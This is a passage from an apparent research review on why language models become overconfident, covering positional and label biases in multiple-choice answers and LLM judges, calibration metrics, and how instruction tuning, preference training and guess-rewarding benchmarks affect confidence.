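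The claim in the title that the models were "more confident" has weaker support. Akimitsu asked the models, in separate requests, to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, rather than to give a probability. They rated the versions with the misleading passage 0.18 points easier on average (*p* = 0.071). A difficulty rating is also a poor substitute for confidence, since its correlation with accuracy on the clean problems was only −0.185. If confidence is measured instead by how often a model repeats the same answer across samples, it was slightly higher with the passage for the models without a reasoning mode and slightly lower for the reasoning models.

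However, a model can become overconfident without its confidence rising. If the models judged the altered problems no harder than the originals but got 12% more of them wrong, their judgements of difficulty did not reflect the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that a model had rated easiest, compared with 6.1 points on the quarter it had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without the passage, so accuracy on those could not fall.

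The problems were private, so neither verbatim recall nor contamination can explain these errors. Wording can evidently mislead a model that has no memory of the question, much as certain phrases in a model's own reasoning can raise its confidence. Learned templates may still be a cause, because the problems cover standard topics such as monopoly, labour supply and price ceilings, and an irrelevant passage could lead a model to use the standard solution for a different textbook problem.

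## Preferences for answer position and label

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested models on MMLU with every correct answer moved to the same position. Llama 30B was right 53.1% of the time with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. This is a positional heuristic, a tendency to favour an option for its place in the list or its label, regardless of its content. Unlike a memorised answer, this heuristic does not depend on the model having seen the question before.

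A positional heuristic can distort token probabilities as well as choices. If a model gives extra probability to A, its confidence in whichever option is labelled A will be too high. But most studies of option order record only the model's choices, and researchers often infer the effect on calibration without measuring it.

### Label or place in the list

When four options are labelled A to D in order, a preference for the letter D looks the same as a preference for the last position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about scientific papers that chose D for 22 of 50 test questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. The options were presented in only one order, so the result doesn't show whether the letter or the position was responsible.

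Zheng and colleagues separated preference for position from preference for label by changing the labels. They first shuffled them, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Shuffling spreads the extra choices caused by a position preference evenly over the letters, but an imbalance caused by a letter preference remains. They then removed the labels and had the model choose among the texts of the options, so that only a position preference could remain. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the possible labels (or positions) of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with none.

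Zheng and colleagues concluded that most of the bias comes from the labels, and that preferences for position are weaker and less regular. But Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still showed pronounced bias without labels, and Llama 2 70B's bias on MMLU rose slightly. Removing the labels also changes the task, which could explain part of the fall in bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out a whole option instead of a letter, and for the open models the researchers compared the likelihoods of the options' texts. The shuffling test avoids that problem, although its odd-looking lists lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%.

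More recent studies have found stronger preferences for position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models the answer options of legal questions without the questions themselves. Changing the option letters tests whthe bias comes from them, and on these items it was "positional first and token-dependent second", meaning that it depended more on an option's position than on its letter.

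The clearest case comes from models that judge other models' writing. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of two summaries of a news article was better. The summaries were labelled A and B and shown in both orders, with the article either before or after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. When the article came last, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the second slot in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first. When the article came first, it chose the first slot in both orders 52 times as often as the second. A fixed preference for a letter cannot explain this reversal, because each letter stayed in the same slot.

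A model's preference for a letter may depend on the prompt. Llama 30B tended to avoid C when the prompt contained no worked examples and to favour it when there were five. The letters of the correct answers in those examples may have suggested a pattern.

Positional preference is also different from recognising the right answer by its content. According to *Does Question Really Matter?*, many models score well above chance when the question is missing, and the size of this effect depends strongly on contamination of their training data and only slightly on the position of the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* separates positional preference from recognition by putting the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct answer in a given slot is the rate at which it chooses that slot, so the four accuracies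 add up to 1. For Nova Pro they added up to 1.085, an average of 27.1%, which the study could not distinguish from chance. Nova Pro favoured some slots but showed no sign of recognising the answers.

### How one preference causes both errors

Zheng and colleagues propose a simple formula for the effect of such a preference on token probabilities. The probability of a label is proportional to the model's preference for that label multiplied by its support for the option that stands there:

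$$P(\text{label } i) = \frac{\pi_i \, s_i}{\sum_j \pi_j \, s_j}$$

Here *π_i* is the preference for label *i* and *s_i* is the support for the option's content. They call *π* a preference for labels, but it also includes any preference for position, because each label always has the same position in an ordinary list. To estimate *π* for a question with four options, they ask it four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under each label. They then average the logarithm of each label's probability. Every option contributes equally to every label's average, so any difference between the averages reflects the preference alone.

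Suppose a question has two options, and the model's preference is 0.7 for the first slot and 0.3 for the second. Suppose also that its support for content is calibrated, so that an option with a support of 0.6 is right 60% of the time. If the better option has a support of 0.6 and stands first, its probability is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.42}{0.54} \approx 0.78$$

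The model chooses it with a confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.60. On another question, the better option has a support of 0.9 and stands second:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

Here the confidence is 0.79 and the accuracy is 0.90. The same preference made the model overconfident by 18 points on one question and underconfident by 11 points on the other.

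On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, mean confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.75, so the model looks almost calibrated. ECE with ten equal bins is just as misleading, because 0.78 and 0.79 fall into the same bin. The errors appear only in a group-wise calibration check that treats answers chosen from the first slot and answers chosen from the second as separate groups.

A fair test would show each question in both orders, which adds two more cases:

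| Support for the better option | Its slot | Option chosen | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | First | Better | 0.78 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| 0.6 | Second | Weaker | 0.61 | 0.40 | +0.21 |
| 0.9 | First | Better | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | Second | Better | 0.79 | 0.90 | −0.11 |

Over both orders, the model is overconfident by 19 points on the close question, because it always chooses the first slot and is right only half the time. It is underconfident by 3 points on the clear question. A slot preference alone can therefore produce a hard-easy effect. Over all four cases, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70, whereas both would be 0.75 without the preference. So the preference makes this model overconfident even when the order is balanced, by raising its confidence and lowering its accuracy.

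The formula assumes that reordering the options does not change the support for their content, and that the preference does not depend on which option is in which position. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models revise their beliefs as evidence accumulates, instead treats position bias as a fixed amount added to the probability at each position. Averaging over rotations then cancels the bias exactly, but the additive form cannot hold for probabilities near 0 or 1. If the first position added 0.2, an option with a support of 0.9 would have a probability of 1.1 there. Under the multiplicative formula, the effect shrinks as the content more clearly favours one option.

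A single set of preferences for each model is also only an approximation. Zheng and colleagues found moderately similar preferences across subjects, so an estimate from one subject could serve for another. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found less consistency in Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In one set of comparisons between pairs of statements, Jev favoured the second slot by 3.6 percentage points, while in another it favoured the first by 0.3 points, although swapping the order changed a similar share of its choices in both sets (8.8% and 8.5%).

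### Falling back on position when unsure

A common explanation is that models rely on the positional heuristic when the content gives them little reason to prefer one option. Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka conjectured in 2023 that order matters when a model is unsure between its two or three leading options. They found that reordering the options could change performance by up to 75% on some benchmarks, according to Megagon's summary of their work, *Order Matters*. They tested only GPT-4 and InstructGPT, and did not separate the effect of an option's label from that of its position.

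In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers, at three levels of uncertainty. At the lowest level, the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer, and the other answer was plausible but wrong. At the middle level, they removed the passage. At the highest, they replaced both answers with irrelevant ones and arbitrarily counted one as correct. They showed every pair in both orders. The table gives the accuracy with the "correct" answer first minus the accuracy with it second, in percentage points.

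| Model | Passage included | Passage removed | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 |

In every model, the difference grew at each step. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three levels without a numerical scale of uncertainty cannot establish that. Some of the differences also reflect replies that named neither option. With the passage removed, Llama gave 507 such replies when the correct answer came first and 2,026 when it came second. If these replies counted as errors, as the published accuracies suggest, they account for about 20 points of Llama's 37-point difference.

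An order effect can grow with uncertainty even if the underlying preference is constant, which can look like a habit of falling back on position when unsure. In the example with a preference of 0.7 to 0.3, swapping the options changes the choice only if the better option's support is below 0.7. If both options have equal support, even a preference of 0.51 to 0.49 decides every answer, provided the model always gives the more probable one. The preference also affects confidence less when one option has much more support. With a preference of 0.7 to 0.3, moving an option from the first slot to the second lowers its probability from 0.70 to 0.30 if the options have equal support, but only from 0.996 to 0.977 if its support is 0.99.

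The changes of sign in the table are harder to explain this way. Phi-4 favoured the second slot when the passage was missing and the first slot when both answers were irrelevant, so its preference must have changed with the task. In a more striking case, Labruna and colleagues tested five models on 807 pairs of arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and all five were much better at identifying the more persuasive argument when it came second. Phi-4 was right 82% of the time in that order and 18% in the other. Labruna and colleagues suggest the models may have learned from online debates that a strong argument often follows the weaker one it answers, but did not test this.

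*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports the broadest test of the conjecture, covering 41 models and 12 benchmarks. The models answered each question once for every rotation of its options. The paper separates two quantities: the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the rotation, and the positional skew, which measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

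The two are easy to confuse in a simple count of letters. Suppose one model changes its answer on 20% of the questions and always chooses A on them. Another changes its answer on 60% of the questions, choosing A half of the time there and dividing the rest equally among B, C and D. Over all rotations, both models give 40% of their answers as A and 20% as each of the other letters, although order affects three times as many questions in the second model. Ok and colleagues prove that the usual pooled measure is the product of the two quantities:

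$$\text{spread of letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

where both the spread and the skew are standard deviations across the letters.

The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across combinations of model and benchmark. Within a combination, the questions that flipped were mostly those on which the two leading options had similar probabilities. This gap in probability separated flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUROC of 0.85, and it also separated them among questions that the model got wrong in every order. The skew followed the model's preference for letters, as estimated by the method of Zheng and colleagues, so this preference predicted which letter a changed answer would move to. These results fit the idea that the preference matters most in close decisions, but Ok and colleagues caution that they have not shown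 that uncertainty causes the flips.

Damaging a model's knowledge gives more direct evidence. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) stored the weights of two small Qwen3 models at lower and lower precision and tested them on 1,200 questions, with the answer options in eight orders. One question asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure. At full precision, the 0.6-billion-parameter model chose "flashlights and extra batteries" in all four rotations of the options. With weights rounded to 4 bits, it chose slot A in all four, regardless of which option was there. Across the whole test, the 4-bit model chose A 78% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 49% to 35%.

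At 3 bits, both Qwen3 models scored at or just above the 25% expected from random guessing, and they chose A 87% and 72% of the time. Random noise of the same strength also left both models at chance and with a preference for some slot. Khan and colleagues suggest that a model without usable information about content chooses by slot, whatever caused the damage. The rounding also changed which slot the smaller model preferred, since it had favoured D at full precision.

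Zarei and colleagues found less support for the conjecture when they compared the pairs of summaries on which judges changed their verdict with the other pairs. The average similarity of the two summaries was 0.876 when the verdict changed and 0.868 when it did not, a negligible difference. Zarei and colleagues still interpret position as a fallback, because nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases of each other. Similarity of wording is also a poor guide to a judge's uncertainty, since one of two similar summaries can contain an important error that the other lacks.

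When a model gets nearly every question right, a test may be unable to show a position preference. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, gave four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 3, questions from five MMLU subjects with the options in every possible order. Tamba could detect the bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above that range, a failure to detect bias means "not measurable, not unbiased". A limit derived by Ok and colleagues explains part of this. If a model's answer to a question changes when the options are rotated, it must be wrong in at least one rotation, so a model that is right on 98% of all four-option attempts can change its answer on at most 8% of the questions.

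The lower limit of 60% does not apply to every test. Labruna et al. and Khan et al. found clear preferences at lower accuracies. Tamba attributes the limit to a general decline in accuracy from A to D in weaker models, which hides differences between subjects.

### How large the effect is now

On English exam questions, the effect is now usually small in large models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment of moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same slot. The figures below show the percentage-point gap between each model's best and worst accuracy over the four slots. The models either had no separate reasoning mode or had it switched off.

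| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. GPT-5.2 and the smallest Qwen3 model fit this conclusion, but the models between them fit it less well. With direct answers, Qwen3-235B had a larger difference than Qwen3-8B. The difference also varied by language. With step-by-step reasoning, it was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic for Qwen3-32B, and 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese for GPT-5.2. The samples in the other languages were smaller, but chance alone is unlikely to produce differences of that size.

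*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studied models that check proposed answers to questions about videos. A weak model tended to choose the earlier options, but among the capable models, accuracy was unrelated to position bias. The paper therefore found a capability threshold, whereas Li and colleagues describe a gradual improvement.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning usually reduced the bias, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased with its reasoning mode switched on. Reasoning may help less when there is no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in four small models that chose between economic options. Asking them to explain their reasoning before choosing increased the estimate from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.384 to 1.520 in Ministral 3 8B. In Qwen3 8B, the estimate went from 0.305 to −1.141, so the bias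 reversed direction and became larger. Reasoning also made most of the models' choices more deterministic, so a weak preference may have become a consistent one.

When a question has no correct answer, high accuracy cannot hide a model's preference for a position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude scenarios about nuclear escalation with five possible responses in random order. Across 29,580 answers, Claude chose the first position 22.1% of the time and the second 18.8%, compared with 20% for an even spread. Chance cannot explain the difference in a sample this large, but the preference is far weaker than those of the small models.

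The size of the bias also depends on how researchers identify the model's answer. Many take the label with the highest next-token probability instead of letting the model write a reply. Earlier work cited by Khan and colleagues found that reading only the first token overstates the bias. One reason may be that a model can give much of its probability to replies that do not begin with a letter. In the two Qwen3 models at full precision, the four answer letters together received only 79% and 73% of the next-token probability, and the rest was ignored. *Selecting or Solving?* found significant bias only in replies that gave a bare letter instead of the requested answer format. This matters for calibration because a label's token probability is also a first-token measure and may reflect a positional preference that would hardly affect the model's written answer.

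The effect of answer order also varies widely between models when they judge which of two answers is better. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed model judges 439 pairs of responses in both orders. They also repeated identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that rate. After this correction, reversing the order changed 37% of verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% by GPT-4o, both from 2024. For five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was at most 6%.

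The same study tested Jev and seven other "typed decision models", and all eight were biased by position. Jev changed eight more verdicts in 100 than chance would explain, and Tev1 changed 24 more. Two of the others, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed no such bias when it judged as an ordinary language model. The conversion must have brought the bias back, but Lukassen and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the further training, the form of the request, the lack of a written explanation or the use of probabilities in place of a written verdict.

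Other judging studies report higher figures. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that swapping two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those of four MiniMax models. In the experiment with news summaries, where the judges had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b changed 24% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 53%. These studies did not subtract chance variation, and the summaries were unusually hard to tell apart. A figure from one judging task therefore poorly predicts the figure for another, even for models of similar age.

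### Evidence about confidence

Labruna, Li, Tamba, Zarei and Yang, each with colleagues, measured only the models' choices. Zheng and colleagues and Ok and colleagues used token probabilities to study preferences and uncertainty, but did not compare confidence with accuracy. These results show that answer order affects which questions models answer correctly, but its effect on calibration is an inference. The inference is reasonable if confidence stays the same while accuracy changes, but it could be wrong if a model is also less confident in the positions where it makes more errors.

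Khan and colleagues measured both confidence and accuracy. With one order of the options at a time, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a mean confidence of 68% and an accuracy of 49%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model had 91% and 67%. The models were thus overconfident by 18 and 24 points. Averaging the probabilities over four orders reduced this to 3 and 8 points, which shows that much of the overconfidence came from answers that changed when the options were reordered. A preference for particular positions may not explain all of it, because averaging lowers confidence whenever the answers disagree, whatever the cause.

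The damaged models illustrate the formula more directly. When all four options have equal support, the formula makes confidence equal to the preference for the favoured slot. At 3 bits, the smaller model could barely distinguish right options from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 25%, but its mean confidence was 77%. It chose A on 87% of the attempts, so its confidence seems to have come mostly from a preference for that slot.

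Position can also affect stated confidence. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw, then compared the two orders while holding accuracy constant. Several models reported lower confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the original design came second. Because accuracy was the same in both orders, their confidence cannot have matched it in both. A study that recorded only choices would have found no effect of position in this comparison.

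In typed decision models, too, looking only at the verdicts misses much of the effect of position. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two responses and found that, for the median model, the probability moved by more than 10 points without changing the verdict about as often as the verdict changed. Repeating a prompt unchanged moved the median model's probability by only 0.3 points on average. Shifts that leave the verdict the same would still affect a user who relies on the probability, for example to decide which verdicts to check.

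The probabilities also support the idea that bias matters most in close decisions. Over most of the cues in the study, including position, 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Lukassen and colleagues found no tendency for better calibrated models to be less biased. On the pairs used for the position test, Tev1 had the largest position bias of the eight models, although its ECE of 0.09 was one of the lower values. The two-option example, where opposite errors nearly cancel, shows how a model can have both a low ECE and a large bias.

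## How training for conversation changes confidence

Memorised answers and positional preferences can affect a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The main rival explanation for overconfidence is that base models are fairly well calibrated and become overconfident when developers train them for conversation. That training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good example replies. In reward or preference training, it learns to produce replies that a program marks as correct or that people prefer. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

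### Why predicting text favours calibration

A base model's training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives 70% to its answers on a set of two-option questions, but only 60% of them are right. Its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If it gave those answers 60% confidence instead, the penalty would be 0.673, the lowest possible with a single confidence level. Training that keeps reducing the penalty therefore pushes token probabilities towards calibration.

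Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this argument from single tokens to whole answers. They measured confidence by agreement among 50 replies to each question, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when adjusting that confidence, based only on its current level, can't reduce the penalty. They then assumed that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. To learn such an adjustment, the model has to predict how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but less plausibly when the answer requires a long calculation.

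In more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. But many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

The argument has limits even for base models. A model with a low penalty over all the training text could still be badly calibrated on a rare kind of question, such as altered versions of familiar questions. The argument also applies only to the probability of giving an answer, not to a number the model writes about that answer. Base models can be poor at writing such numbers. In the study described next, six base models rated given answers, and their average ECE was 0.096 for P(True) but 0.393 for a written percentage.

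### Six models before and after instruction tuning

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. They gave MMLU questions to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and read the token probabilities of the answer letters. They tested each instruction-tuned model with both the chat format and the base model's plain prompt. The table gives the ECE.

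| Model | Base, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning added 13.1 points to the average ECE, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose at both steps, by 3.7 and 1.1 points, so wrong answers becoming more common can't explain the worse calibration. The overconfidence is clearest in Gemma 3 4B. With the chat format, it was wrong on 42% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.42, which is what a model with that error rate scores if it is almost certain of every answer.

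Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a method that scores all four options of each question, but it could not produce a Brier score as high as Gemma's 0.416 at this accuracy. The figures probably cover only the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

The increase in expected calibration error (ECE) after instruction tuning varied widely, from 5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 36 in Gemma 3 4B. "Instruction tuning" covers many different training methods, so comparing finished models cannot show which part of the training caused the increase.

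The increase was even larger on open factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 questions, using the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities as confidence. ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 for the base models and from 0.262 to 0.400 for the instruction-tuned ones. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, which explains part of the rise in ECE.

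Sampling again often did not reveal these confident errors, because the instruction-tuned models repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. A measure of disagreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones.

In Huang and colleagues' results, the chat format often seems to account for more of the increase than changes in the models' weights do, although they attribute most of it to the weights. Llama 3 8B made 18 of these confident errors as a base model. After instruction tuning, it made 637 with the chat format but only 108 with the base model's plain prompt, so the change in weights alone accounts for about 15% of the increase. The same calculation gives 34% for Qwen3-8B and 51% for Mistral 7B. These shares are rough, since the count for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B is 924 in this experiment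 and 1,768 in the main one.

Kim and Kang found that the token probability of a free-text answer depends heavily on the text before it. This may be why the format matters more for free-text answers than it did for answer letters.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format also shows who gave an answer. To test whether this affects confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the instruction-tuned models questions with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence with P(True), a written percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many points higher the models' confidence was when the answer appeared as their own reply.

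| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average of six models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without answer options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On MMLU, ECE was also higher for the models' "own" answers, by 9.8 to 26.1 points on average. The researchers asked the models for their confidence in each of the four options in turn. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's, so the models were overconfident about both but more so about their own.

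Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. That would be a reasonable inference in ordinary use, since a model's reply is usually its best guess and more likely to be right than a random option. In the main experiment, however, the researchers presented every option as the model's reply, including three wrong ones per question, so the 16 to 27 points may overstate the effect for answers that a model chooses itself. The effect was mostly smaller on the tasks with a single answer per question, though still 8 to 20 points.

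One prompt also asked whether "your answer" was correct, while the other asked about "the answer", so the experiment does not separate the effect of the turn from that of the word "your". The effect also varied by model. For written percentages on MMLU, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Training for reward instead of prediction

Reward training changes what the best token probability is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which are right with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the model earns 1 point for a right answer. If it gives the likelier answer with probability *q*, its expected reward is

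$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The expected reward is highest at *q* = 1, where the model gives the same answer every time, with a token probability of 100%, although that answer is right only 60% of the time. Training it to predict text would have rewarded a probability of 60%.

Preference training can have a similar effect. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss always falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, however large the difference already is.

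Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version trained with DPO. Huang and colleagues continued DPO on a Mistral model for ten passes through the data. Between the first pass and the last, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The loss of accuracy can explain only about 5 points of the 13-point rise in ECE, so confidence must have risen too. However, ten passes is an extreme amount of training. After one pass, a modified method designed to limit the effect gave almost the same ECE as ordinary DPO.

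Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ran an experiment with better controls, but its results are less clear. They trained Qwen3-4B further on the same data in three ways. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034 after supervised training, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after reward training. They conclude that reward and preference training cause overconfidence. But the model's ECE was 0.163 before the experiment, so neither method made calibration worse. Because the model had already been through reward training, the experiment could test whether supervised training repairs calibration, but not how the original reward training affected it.

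Supervised fine-tuning may also make a model's confidence less accurate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could produce random outputs with specified probabilities. Instruction tuning made Mistral 7B worse at this, although its developers describe only supervised training for that version. Qwen2.5's error was 0.203 as a base model and 0.168 after further training on trillions of tokens of other text, but 0.540 after instruction tuning. Producing random outputs is a different task from judging an answer, but the results suggest that stages other than reward training can concentrate a model's probability on too few outputs.

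### Reward models that prefer confident wording

An incentive to repeat the most likely answer explains high token probabilities, but not the confidence that models state in their replies. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this stated confidence comes from training with a reward model. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores confident replies higher whether or not they are right, the language model will learn to sound confident.

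Leng and colleagues tested the reward models on replies that people had preferred or rejected. They made two copies of each reply and added a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the reply.

This is good evidence of a bias in reward models, but its effect on the language models was small. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence when the models answered directly, averaged over six sets of questions.

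| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.426 | 0.396 |
| Reward training without requests for confidence | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| Reward training with requests for confidence | 0.459 | 0.411 |

Ordinary reward training hardly changed the ECE, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harmful to calibration. The training prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so responses rarely included one that could affect the reward. When the researchers asked for one in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, ECE was 5 points higher in Llama and 1 point higher in Mistral than with ordinary reward training. When the models reasoned before answering, these requests raised Llama's average ECE from 0.298 to 0.348 but lowered Mistral's on most of the question sets.

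The models were also severely overconfident before any reward training. With supervised training alone, Llama answered 12% of the GSM8K questions correctly when it had to answer directly, and its ECE was 0.861, so its mean stated confidence must have been about 98%. A biased reward model cannot have caused this overconfidence and could hardly have raised the model's confidence further.

### Grading that rewards guessing

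Kalai and colleagues partly blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply that contains falsehoods. Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests will favour models that guess.

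They propose choosing a threshold *t*, stating it in the instructions, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

The average score for answering is positive only when *c*, the chance of being correct, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 50%, the model loses 1 point for an error, so a guess with a 30% chance of being correct scores −0.4 on average and the model should abstain. With a threshold of 90%, it loses 9 points for an error.

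A reward for guessing explains why a model answers, but not by itself why it states high confidence. If the grader checks only the answer, "Washington, 30% sure" and "Washington, 99% sure" earn the same score, so the reward encourages neither honest nor exaggerated confidence. Explaining the exaggeration requires a further assumption, such as a grader that counts hedged answers as abstentions or a reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording.

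The argument works better for token probabilities, because a reward for right answers favours giving the most likely answer every time. Even with the proposed deduction, a model does best by always giving the most likely answer whenever answering is better than abstaining. The deduction could therefore teach a model when to abstain but leave its token probabilities too high.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a simpler version of the argument, which does not assume that training rewards exaggeration. Developers generally do not measure calibration, so training that improves accuracy can damage it without anyone correcting the damage.

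### Combining with memorised answers and positional preferences

Base models are well calibrated, which limits how much overconfidence memorisation and positional preferences can explain. The six base models had an average ECE of only 0.062 on MMLU, a public test with ample opportunity for both. Neither had caused a large overall calibration error before instruction tuning.

Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation for many of the errors that appear after training for conversation. In the study by Huang and colleagues, confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. A model is less likely to have memorised answers about these subjects than about famous ones.

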